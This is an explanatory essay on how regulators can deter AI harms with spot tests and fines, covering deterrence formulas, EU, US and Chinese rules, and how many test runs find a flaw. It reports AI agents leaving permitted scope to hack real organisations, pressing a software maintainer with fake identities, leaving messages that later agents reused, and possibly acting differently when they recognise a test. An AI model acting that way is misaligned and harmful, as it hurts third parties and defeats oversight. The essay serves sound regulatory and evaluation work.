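# Spot Tests and Fines for AI Harms That Testing Catches Only Sometimes

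## Harm, tests and the expected fine

A regulator that cannot watch every firm all the time can inspect some of them, at times the firms do not choose, and fine the ones that fail. Tax authorities do this when they audit a fraction of returns. In their economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace the economic study of such enforcement to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's 1789 writing on deterrence, and its revival to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. A central question in that literature is how large a penalty must be when the authority catches only some offenders.

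In a spot test, a regulator or someone acting for it tests an AI system at a time or on a sample that the developer does not choose. For example, a tester might send a released chatbot several hundred requests for help breaking into computer networks, and the regulator might fine the developer if the chatbot helps. Such tests can miss flaws. A developer that knows this will give less weight to the threat of a fine, and the regulator has to allow for that when it sets the fine and decides how often to test.

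### Harm that falls on others

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. If a company releases a chatbot that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, while the company keeps its subscription income. Because the loss does not appear in the company's accounts, the company has too little financial reason to spend money on preventing such attacks.

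AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can also do such damage without a criminal's help. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that agents undergoing an OpenAI cyber-security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites that attack as a case of one firm's agents imposing costs on another. He also models misalignment itself, an AI system's pursuit of ends its owner did not intend, as an externality. In his model, each investor in AI capacity takes the risk of an economy-wide loss as given, although all the investors' agents together raise that risk by diverting capacity.

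Polinsky and Shavell point out that private suits work when victims know who injured them, and that society may need public investigators when they do not. A hospital that has lost its records to an attacker may never learn whether the attacker used an AI system, let alone which one.

A public authority has its own difficulty, which is that it cannot easily see how careful a developer was. Safety work includes screening the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, paying people to try to break those refusals, and holding back a release until the staff have fixed what they found. All of this happens inside the company over months. The finished system is much easier to reach, since anyone with access can put questions to it. A spot test makes use of that. It gives evidence about whether the flaw is there, and leaves the regulator to infer the rest. (Sending inspectors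 in to watch the work is a different instrument, direct observation, with costs of its own.)

### The model and a running example

The table sets out the quantities that the argument needs. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real developer or test.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Test frequency: the chance that a given developer's system faces a test in a given year | 0.25 |
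| s | Test sensitivity: the chance that a test finds a flaw that is there | 0.4 |
| p | Detection probability: q × s | 0.10 |
| a | False-alarm rate: the chance that a test condemns a system that meets the rule | 0 to begin with |
| c | Saving from skipping safety work: what the developer gains by leaving required work undone, including earlier release | $200 million |
| h | Expected harm to others if the developer skips the work | $500 million |
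| F | The fine | to be worked out |
| M | Fine ceiling: the largest fine that the law allows or that the developer can pay, whichever is smaller | none to begin with |

The developer pays a fine only if the regulator tests it, which happens one year in four, and the test finds the flaw, which happens four times in ten. The detection probability is the product of the two, or one in ten. The example covers a single year and a single release, and it assumes that skipping the work always leaves the flaw in place, doing the work always removes it, and every flaw found leads to a fine.

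Suppose also that the developer is risk neutral, which means that it treats a one-in-ten chance of paying $2 billion as equivalent to a certain bill of $200 million. If it skips the safety work, it gains c and faces an expected fine (the fine times the probability of having to pay it) of p × F. If it does the work, it forgoes c and pays nothing. So it does the work when

c ≤ p × F, or equivalently F ≥ c / p.

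This is the deterrence rule. In the example, c / p is $200 million divided by 0.10, so the smallest fine that deters is $2 billion. At exactly $2 billion, the developer is indifferent between complying and not complying. In the model it then complies, but a cautious regulator would set a somewhat higher fine. If the fine ceiling M is below c / p, no fine the regulator can impose will deter the developer at that detection probability.

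A fine equal to the harm is far too small. With F at $500 million, the expected fine is only $50 million, so the developer gains $150 million by skipping the work, while other people bear an expected loss of $500 million. Testing more often closes the gap only slowly. If the regulator tested every developer every year, q would be 1, p would rise to 0.4, and the expected fine would reach $200 million, which is just enough. With a less sensitive test, a fine equal to the harm would be too small even with annual testing.

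Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article, shows that if conviction were certain and cost nothing, the best fine would equal the harm that one more offence does to the rest of society. In a footnote he adds that the fine should exceed the harm when the probability of conviction is below one, and he sees this as the intellectual justification for awards such as the triple damages of American antitrust suits. Tripling is the right correction if the authority catches one offender in three, but in the running example it catches one in ten, so tripling would be too small.

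### Stopping the violation or pricing the harm

The general correction is to divide the harm by the probability of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, work it through with a harm of $1,000 and a 25% chance of detection. The fine is $4,000, and because the offender pays it one time in four, the expected fine is $1,000, the same as the harm. In symbols,

F = h / p, so that p × F = h.

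This is the harm rule, and 1/p is the multiplier. In the running example, the multiplier is 10 and the fine is $5 billion. If the state spends money to collect the fine, that cost is added to it without the multiplier, because the state bears the cost only when it catches someone. In their example, Polinsky and Shavell set this cost at $500 and get a fine of $4,500.

Both rules lead the developer in the example to do the work, but they have different aims. The deterrence rule sets the fine high enough to cancel the developer's gain, whatever the harm. The harm rule makes the developer treat other people's losses as its own, then leaves the decision to the developer.

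The two differ when the saving is larger than the harm. Suppose the safety work would make a second developer miss a whole product cycle, so that its c is $700 million while h stays at $500 million. Facing a fine of $5 billion, it compares $700 million with an expected fine of $500 million and skips the work. This is the intended outcome under the harm rule, because the gain exceeds the loss. A regulator that wants the work done anyway has to set the fine at $7 billion or more.

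Which outcome is better depends on whether the developer's saving should count as a benefit to society. Polinsky and Shavell count offenders' gains, and they note that excluding them would make more acts undesirable and raise both the best penalty and the best level of enforcement. An AI developer's gain from an earlier release is probably a mix. Some of it benefits society, since users get a useful product sooner. The rest is business that would otherwise have gone to a competitor, which is worth a lot to the developer and little to anyone else. The larger the share taken from competitors, the weaker the case for letting a developer skip the work and pay the fine.

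When the law requires particular safety work and exempts developers that do it from the fine, the regulator can choose from a wider range of fines. Polinsky and Shavell give the case of a $700 precaution that would prevent the $1,000 harm. With detection at 25%, any fine above $2,800 secures the precaution, including the $4,000 fine. A larger fine does not deter useful activity, because people can avoid it by complying. In the running example, then, $2 billion is the minimum, and $5 billion is one of the higher amounts that would work.

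There is good reason to aim for the higher point, because the regulator does not know c, and the developer, which does, has an incentive to understate it. Polinsky and Shavell (1994) argue in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that when the harm greatly exceeds the gain, even a small underestimate of the gain can lead an injurer to go ahead, whereas a comparable error about the harm will not. In the running example, if the true saving is $250 million but the regulator believes it is $200 million, it sets a fine of $2 billion. The expected fine is then only $200 million, so the developer skips the work and the $500 million of expected harm follows. If the regulator instead uses the harm rule and underestimates the harm by the same fifth, it sets a fine of $4 billion, the expected fine is $400 million, and the developer still does the work.

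The same cushion protects against overestimating how often the test catches the flaw. A $5 billion fine deters the developer with the $200 million saving as long as p is at least 0.04, while a $2 billion fine requires a p of at least 0.10. The cushion exists only because the harm in this example is two and a half times the saving, and it would nearly disappear for a flaw whose harm is close to the saving.

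Stopping every violation can also cost more than it is worth, even when every violation does harm. *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow, 1989) studies acts that do at least as much harm as they benefit the person who commits them. In one numerical example, each act does harm of 1, nine people in ten gain 0.1 from it, and the tenth gains 1. People dislike risk, and enforcement gets steeply more expensive as the chance of detection rises. Deterring everybody costs more than 0.94 and leaves everyone worse off than no deterrence at all. Deterring only the nine in ten costs about 0.0005 and prevents harm of 0.9. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a regulator may reasonably accept that a few developers with unusually large savings will not comply.

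### False alarms and imperfect safety work

So far a developer that does the work pays nothing. In practice a test may condemn a system that meets the rule, perhaps because a grader misread a harmless answer. A careful developer then faces an expected fine of q × a × F, and the threat has to work through the difference between the two developers' prospects:

c ≤ q × (s − a) × F.

Polinsky and Shavell reach the same expression in their treatment of legal mistakes. Both kinds of error weaken deterrence, because missed flaws lower the expected fine for skipping the work and false alarms raise it for doing the work. With a false-alarm rate a of 0.05, the smallest fine that deters rises from $2 billion to about $2.3 billion, and the careful developer faces an expected fine of nearly $29 million despite doing nothing wrong. If a equalled s, so that the test flagged safe and flawed systems equally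 often, no fine would deter.

Safety work that sometimes fails has a similar effect. Suppose the work cuts the chance of a flaw from certainty to one in five. A developer that does the work still faces a fifth of the expected fine for skipping it, so the work reduces its expected fine by only four-fifths, and the smallest fine that deters rises to $2.5 billion. The regulator could excuse developers that can show they did the work, but it would then have to judge the work, which it finds hard to observe.

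### Fines before and after the harm

All of these fines punish a flaw that a test finds before anyone is hurt. A legislature could instead fine the developer only after harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the choice with a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. A $10 million penalty after a spill and a $1 million penalty for using the tank give the firm the same incentive, provided the authority would always catch the firm under either penalty. The firm may be able to pay $1 million but not $10 million, which favours fining it before a spill.

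Spot tests do not always catch the developer, so the fine needed to deter it may be larger or smaller than a fine imposed after the harm. Suppose the $500 million of expected harm in the running example is a 5% chance of a $10 billion disaster. Even if investigators always traced the disaster to the developer, a fine after the event would have to be $4 billion to deter, against $2 billion for a flaw found in a spot test. If they traced it half the time, the fine would have to be $8 billion, and a developer facing claims from a $10 billion disaster might have no money left to pay it. If the same expected harm were instead a 50% chance of a $1 billion loss, a fine of $400 million after the event would be enough, provided the loss was always traced. The fine for a flaw found by a test is smaller only when the test is more likely to catch the developer than the harm is to happen and be traced.

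That points towards testing for rare and very large harms, and towards fines after the event for common ones that leave clear evidence. But fines after the event can be easier to set. Polinsky and Shavell observe that the expected harm from an act may be hard to calculate even when the actual harm is easy to measure. An estimate of $500 million for a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone would be open to much dispute. A regulator can use both kinds of fine, since the developer adds the two expected fines together when it decides. But if each expected fine already equals the expected harm, the developer faces twice the expected harm in total, and a regulator following the harm rule would have to reduce the fines.

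## What regulators may test and fine today

For the scheme in the running example, a regulator needs the legal power to run spot tests and to fine the developer based on the results. No AI law in force in December 2026 clearly gives a regulator both powers over the most capable models, though the European Union comes closest. American state laws authorize fines against developers mainly over documents and reports, while China makes providers test their own services and keeps services that fail off the market.

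### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 separates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, from AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the models, and national authorities supervise most of the products. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), enforcement began for both on 2 August 2026.

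The Commission would normally begin by requesting information. Under Article 91, in the version of the act on the Commission's website, it can ask a developer for the documentation the act already requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It may check whether the developer complies with the act, if the documents have not settled the matter. It may also investigate "systemic risks", the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, "in particular" after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The phrase "in particular" suggests that the AI Office could act without an alert,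 and perhaps test models regularly. But the article does not mention random testing, and the AI Office must give reasons when it requests access and set a period for the developer to provide it, so the developer knows an evaluation is coming.

A developer need not know what the evaluators will ask. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission make a developer switch off logging that would record the evaluators' use of the model, because a developer could otherwise read the questions and repair only those answers. Evaluators can also ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. If the Commission appoints outside experts to do the testing, it must look at any contracts they have had with a developer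 over at least the previous 12 months.

The AI Office does not have to request access, however. It could presumably open an account and prompt a released model as any customer does, without telling the developer. That would be a true spot test, though with far less access.

### What happens after a bad result

The maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore matters only once turnover passes €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion the ceiling is €600 million. (Whether that is enough depends on the detection probability, and belongs with the setting of the fine.)

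Under *Article 101*, the Commission can impose this fine on a developer that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the act
- fails to supply documents or information, or supplies misleading information
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested
- refuses access for an evaluation.

A dangerous test result is not on the list, but it can be evidence of an infringement, since developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission would also have to show intent or negligence, which requires knowing something about how the developer worked. Spot tests were supposed to spare the regulator much of that inquiry. The running example assumes that every flaw a test finds leads to a fine, which is doubtful under the AI Act.

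The Commission can instead request mitigation measures under *Article 93* when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. This helps remove a flaw the Commission has already found, but does much less to prevent one. Suppose that the developer in the running example, if caught, only had to do the $200 million of skipped work after all. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, skipping the work would have an expected cost of $20 million, so the developer would skip it.

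The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost a developer far more than a repair. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on an initial finding that the developer appears to have broken the act. A fine takes longer. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if a court case suspends it. An infringement that escapes the tests in 2026 could still lead to a fine if a former employee reveals it in 2030.

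### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

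The Commission then wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about that summer's incidents, in which the companies' agents had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

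In early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". By then there was no public sign of an Article 92 evaluation, and the Commission had announced no fine against a model developer. On the public record, the test frequency q for general-purpose models in the EU has been zero. Most of what the Commission knows about the break-outs comes from the companies, which disclosed them.

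This may reflect limited capacity more than unwillingness, since the powers were four months old. In September the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), from the German trade news site etailment. The AI Office was also hiring 38 more people to monitor AI companies, according to WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to back evaluations and, where needed, fines. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the means to check those declarations.

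### Products, and inspections without notice

The rules for products leave more room for surprise tests and inspections. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The new *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems. Such authorities normally police products like toys and machinery, and the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets them inspect premises without notice and obtain samples under a cover identity. If those powers carry over in full, the AI Office can test a chatbot under a cover identity, even though its formal request for the underlying model comes with a deadline. A draft of the amendments, described in Agence Europe's *Second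 compromise on revision of AI Act*, also provided for physical inspections with access to premises, documents, employees and data.

Regulators do not yet have many rules to enforce with such a test. The requirements for high-risk systems, such as recruitment and credit-scoring tools, do not start until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But chatbots must already tell users that they are machines, and breaches can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Since 2 December 2026 the act has also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine for breaking that ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban covers a narrow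 harm, but it is the part of EU law closest to a fine for a failed spot test, because a tester who got such an image out of a product would have much of the evidence needed to prove a breach.

Italy has gone furthest with surprise visits. An implementing law published on 8 October 2026 makes the National Cybersecurity Agency the country's main enforcer of the AI Act and lets it inspect without notice, according to Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026). Inspectors will mostly deal with local companies and subsidiaries, because developers elsewhere build most of the models used in Italy. Outdated local records are likely to decide many inspections, according to the same commentary. On an unannounced visit, inspectors can check whether a bank kept the required logs, but they are unlikely to find out whether the model behind its software will help someone break into a hospital.

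### The United States

No US federal law requires advanced models to be tested. According to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, the administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, including a framework for government cyber-security evaluations. The best known is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord sets no penalty for breaking these promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately offered to host outside evaluators inside their companies, a form of direct observation. Testing in Britain is also voluntary. Its AI Security Institute has tested many models before release, but developers can decline, and *TIME* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had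 not given the institute early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer violates the act by failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about risk, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The act does not closely define what counts as one violation, so the Attorney General could argue that each missed requirement, or each model, is a separate one. The act does not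 give state officials the right to test models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has much the same design. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by adding annual independent compliance audits from 2028, though developers can prepare for an audit they expect every year. Connecticut's law covers only internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

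Congress is considering stricter rules. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small specialist news site. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to evaluate risks and set binding standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million, compared with $1 million in California. In early October, the bill had no date for a committee vote. A draft in the House of Representatives would instead override state laws on AI development for three years, which could include much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

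### China's sampling tests

Of the rules discussed here, only China's fix sample sizes and pass marks. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Since February 2024, TC260-003, a technical document from the national cyber-security standards committee, has set out how to do the assessment. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted the approach in November 2025. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but a provider that wants to complete its filing has a strong reason to follow it.

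TC260-003 requires sampling at three points:

- **Training data.** Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Keyword or classifier software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and there the mark is 98%.
- **Answers.** The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the service, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
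- **Refusals.** The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a similar sample of harmless ones.

The rule on harmless questions stops a provider from passing by refusing everything. However, the pass mark for answers is an average across all the risks, and the bank needs as few as 50 questions on some of them. If a service answered all 50 badly and the other 1,950 well, it would score 97.5% and pass comfortably. Testing before harm occurs makes most sense for rare and severe flaws, and an average over many risks is a poor way to find them.

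The provider writes the questions, chooses when to test and marks the answers, or hires someone to do it, so this is not a spot test even though the sampling is random. For a self-assessment, three managers, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report. Officials also run their own tests. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China was putting large batches of questions to companies' models, many of them on politically sensitive subjects. One company failed the first time without learning clearly why, and took months to pass.

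Failure mainly delays the provider, which has to retrain or filter the model and try again. It cannot properly offer the service to the public until the filing goes through. For a company competing to launch first, a delay of months may hurt more than a fine. After launch, the authorities can inspect the service and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. The Interim Measures refer to other laws for penalties, and otherwise provide for warnings, orders to correct and suspension of the service. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases.

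### The rules side by side

The table covers binding rules in force by January 2027.

| Rule | What the regulator or provider tests or inspects | Notice | Maximum penalty | Random testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents; the model itself, up to its weights and source code | Request with reasons and a deadline | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | No provision |
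| EU AI Act, products under the AI Office | Chatbots and other systems from the model's own developer | Probably none needed | €15 million or 3% for most duties; €35 million or 7% for banned practices | Possible, but not required |
| Italy's implementing law | Companies that supply or use AI systems in Italy | None needed | Up to the AI Act's ceilings | Surprise visits, at no fixed rate |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework and incident reports | No state tests | $1 million per violation | No |
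| New York, RAISE Act | Safety documents and incident reports | No state tests | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | No |
| China, TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | Training data, answers and refusals | The provider chooses the time of its own test | Refusal of the filing; fines under other laws of up to 10 million yuan | Random samples, which the provider draws |

In China, a bad test result can keep a service off the market, although the measures set no fine for failing the test. The EU can fine a company if a test catches its product doing something the AI Act bans outright. If a test shows that a general-purpose model has one of the most dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber-attacks, the Commission must also prove negligence or wait for the developer to ignore an order before it can impose a fine. Its clearest grounds for a fine are still missing documents, misleading answers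 and refusal of access.

The only ground for a fine in California's law that goes beyond paperwork is a developer's failure to follow its own framework. An outside test could help detect such a failure. If a company has promised not to release a model that gives substantial help with cyber-attacks, and a university laboratory shows that its released model does, the Attorney General has a reason to ask whether the company kept its promise. But the company writes the framework, so if it promises less, there are fewer violations for a test to reveal.

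## Measuring how often a test finds the harm

In the running example, the regulator's test had a sensitivity s of 0.4, meaning that it found four flaws in ten. A real regulator would have to estimate s, and a mistake would be serious, because halving s doubles the smallest fine that deters.

A test of an AI system consists of many runs, in each of which the tester gives the system a task or question and a grader (a person or another AI model) marks what it does. Chatbots and agents generate text partly at random, so the same task can end well in one run and badly in the next. The rate of a flaw, r, is the share of runs in which it appears, and a short test can easily miss a flaw with a low rate.

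### How many runs a test needs

If the runs are independent, each comes out clean with probability 1 − r, and all n of them come out clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. So the test shows the flaw at least once with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If a flaw appears in one run in ten, ten runs will catch it about 65% of the time, and 29 runs will catch it 95% of the time. When a flaw appears at a low rate r, a 95% chance of catching it takes roughly 3 / r runs.

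The tester can use the same formula to interpret a clean result. If all n runs were clean, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 / n, because a higher rate would produce at least one bad run more than 95% of the time. If a chatbot refuses all of 300 requests for help breaking into computer networks, its true failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, criminals who sent it a million such requests would get 10,000 useful answers.

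Runs with agents take longer than questions to a chatbot, but they are still cheap next to the fines in the running example. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to take over a simulated company network, its median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so 300 runs would cost about $129,000. Designing a test that brings out the flaw at all is the expensive part.

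### What the British results imply

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set AI agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

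Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%. At that rate, a tester needs about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With 122 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 4.5% to 14%, so the tester might need between about 20 and 65 runs.

The average also hides large differences between the models. AISI traced two of the unsanctioned actions to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which leaves Mythos 5 with nine runs that included such actions.

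| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | about 103 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | unknown | unknown |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | about 35 |

A tester who planned 35 runs based on the average would almost always catch Mythos 5, but would catch GPT-5.6 Sol only 64% of the time. The 64% is a rough estimate, because one bad run in 35 is consistent with any rate from below 0.1% to 15%. The other five models had about nine runs each if AISI divided the runs evenly, and nine clean runs cannot rule out a rate of 28%.

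The nine bad runs of Mythos 5 were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents working on the same challenge found and used the accounts. AISI also says the 19 actions it counted came mainly from one sustained line of activity.

AISI then built a simulation to measure this behaviour without putting anyone at risk. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had a model write 100 scenarios in which an agent was stuck on a hacking challenge and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated the network and the people in it, and the researchers ran each scenario five times. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the target uses.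 GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

At those rates, a tester needs about 9 runs for a 95% chance of catching GPT-6 Astra and about 46 for the same chance with GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of 8 runs would catch GPT-6 Astra 94% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 41% of the time, and the 41% is about the sensitivity in the running example. So a regulator cannot quote one s for a test without saying how often the flaw appears.

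The same caution applies to GPT-5.5's clean record, because AISI tested that model on fewer scenarios. If that meant 50 runs, the record would be consistent with a rate of about 6%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Souly and colleagues also treat all their rates as lower bounds, because some agents were still trying to create a fake account when their runs reached the limit.

### Tests with the safeguards off

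In both sets of tests AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity in customer products. It did this in the July runs to measure the models' full hacking ability, and in the simulation to measure how often they would misbehave without the filters. In July it also gave the agents open internet access, and OpenAI notes that they had no explicit instructions on how they could use it. AISI says that these conditions do not reflect how the public accesses the models, and that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

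So the rates above do not measure how often a released product would attack anyone. If the filters stopped nine attacks in ten, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the simulation would fall from 6.3% to 0.63%, and a tester would need about 475 runs instead of 46. A regulator that tests the public product through an ordinary account, as the AI Office could, would meet those filters. It might get a version without them through a request under Article 92, but the request would alert the developer.

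Testing without filters also affects the false-alarm rate. A model that misbehaves only with its filters off may meet a law that requires a safe product, and a fine based on that test would then punish a compliant developer. The same result would be a correct finding if the law requires a safe model. The model's own behavior also matters because filters can fail. In February 2026, according to the list of publications on its website, AISI described an automated attack that produces prompts able to get past the best-defended systems. Three hundred refusals therefore put a limit on how often the product fails ordinary users, but they are little evidence of how it would respond to an attacker with such a tool.

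### Why more runs do not cure a blind spot

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario share everything the tester wrote into it. If that scenario does not bring out the flaw, running it again will not help.

Suppose that a flaw has an average rate of 6.3%, like GPT-5.6 Sol's, but that only one scenario in five ever triggers it. In those scenarios it appears in 31.5% of runs, and in the others never. A tester with 50 runs to spend could spread them in different ways:

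| How the tester spends 50 runs | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| One scenario, 50 times | 20% |
| Ten scenarios, 5 times each | 84% |
| Fifty scenarios, once each | 96% |

The tester with one scenario gets stuck at 20% however many runs follow, because four times in five the scenario was the wrong one.

Statisticians express the same loss as an effective sample size. If each scenario gets k runs, and results within a scenario have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), then n runs are worth about

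n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With five runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, which is an illustrative value, 500 runs are worth about 167. HiBayES, a statistical tool that AISI published in 2025, models this layered structure.

Using many scenarios only helps if they differ in the ways that matter, and one author may leave the same gap in all of them. Let b be the share of flawed systems whose flaw nothing in the test can trigger. Then

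s = (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ],

taking r as the rate in the systems where the test can trigger the flaw. With b at 0.6, no number of runs lifts s above 0.4. The running example's sensitivity could therefore come from a test that is too short, which a little more money would fix, or from one that cannot see six flaws in ten. The difference also matters for repeated tests. Two independent tests with a sensitivity of 0.4 would together find 64% of flaws, while two tests with the same blind spot might find only 40%.

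In AISI's tests, a small change to the instructions made a harmful behaviour much harder to find. Souly and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra 50 times on the ten scenarios that had most often brought out the behaviour in early tests, and it attacked in 26 runs. They then added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." With that sentence, the model attacked in 4 of 49 runs. A tester needs about four runs to be 95% sure of seeing an attack at the original rate, and about 35 at the lower rate. A tester who happened to write clearer instructions and stopped after ten runs would have missed the behaviour more than four times in ten.

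Two tests can even rank the same models in opposite orders. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's launch figures, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. (Socket sells software security, so it has a commercial interest in such attacks.) In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than four. Both results may be right for the situations tested. But a regulator relying on OpenAI's figures would have looked for the flaw in the wrong model, and repeating OpenAI's test would not have revealed the mistake.

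Testers also tend to look for harms that have already happened. AISI built its simulation after agents had attacked real software projects, and it says its July incident went further than it had anticipated. Souly and colleagues think it very unlikely that they found every relevant form of bad behaviour, because they looked for only one kind. So s may be close to zero in the first year of a new kind of flaw, and it rises once somebody has been attacked.

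Faults in the test itself also repeat from run to run, so more runs make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. In AISI's July challenge, some prompts wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the task without leaving its permitted scope. In the simulated company network, which AISI reported on in December, a badly configured router let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because of a misconfiguration.

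The remedy is to vary the scenarios, using different authors, infrastructure and levels of access. Even then, the model may recognise a simulation and behave differently. This problem, called evaluation awareness, needs separate treatment.

### Searching for planted flaws

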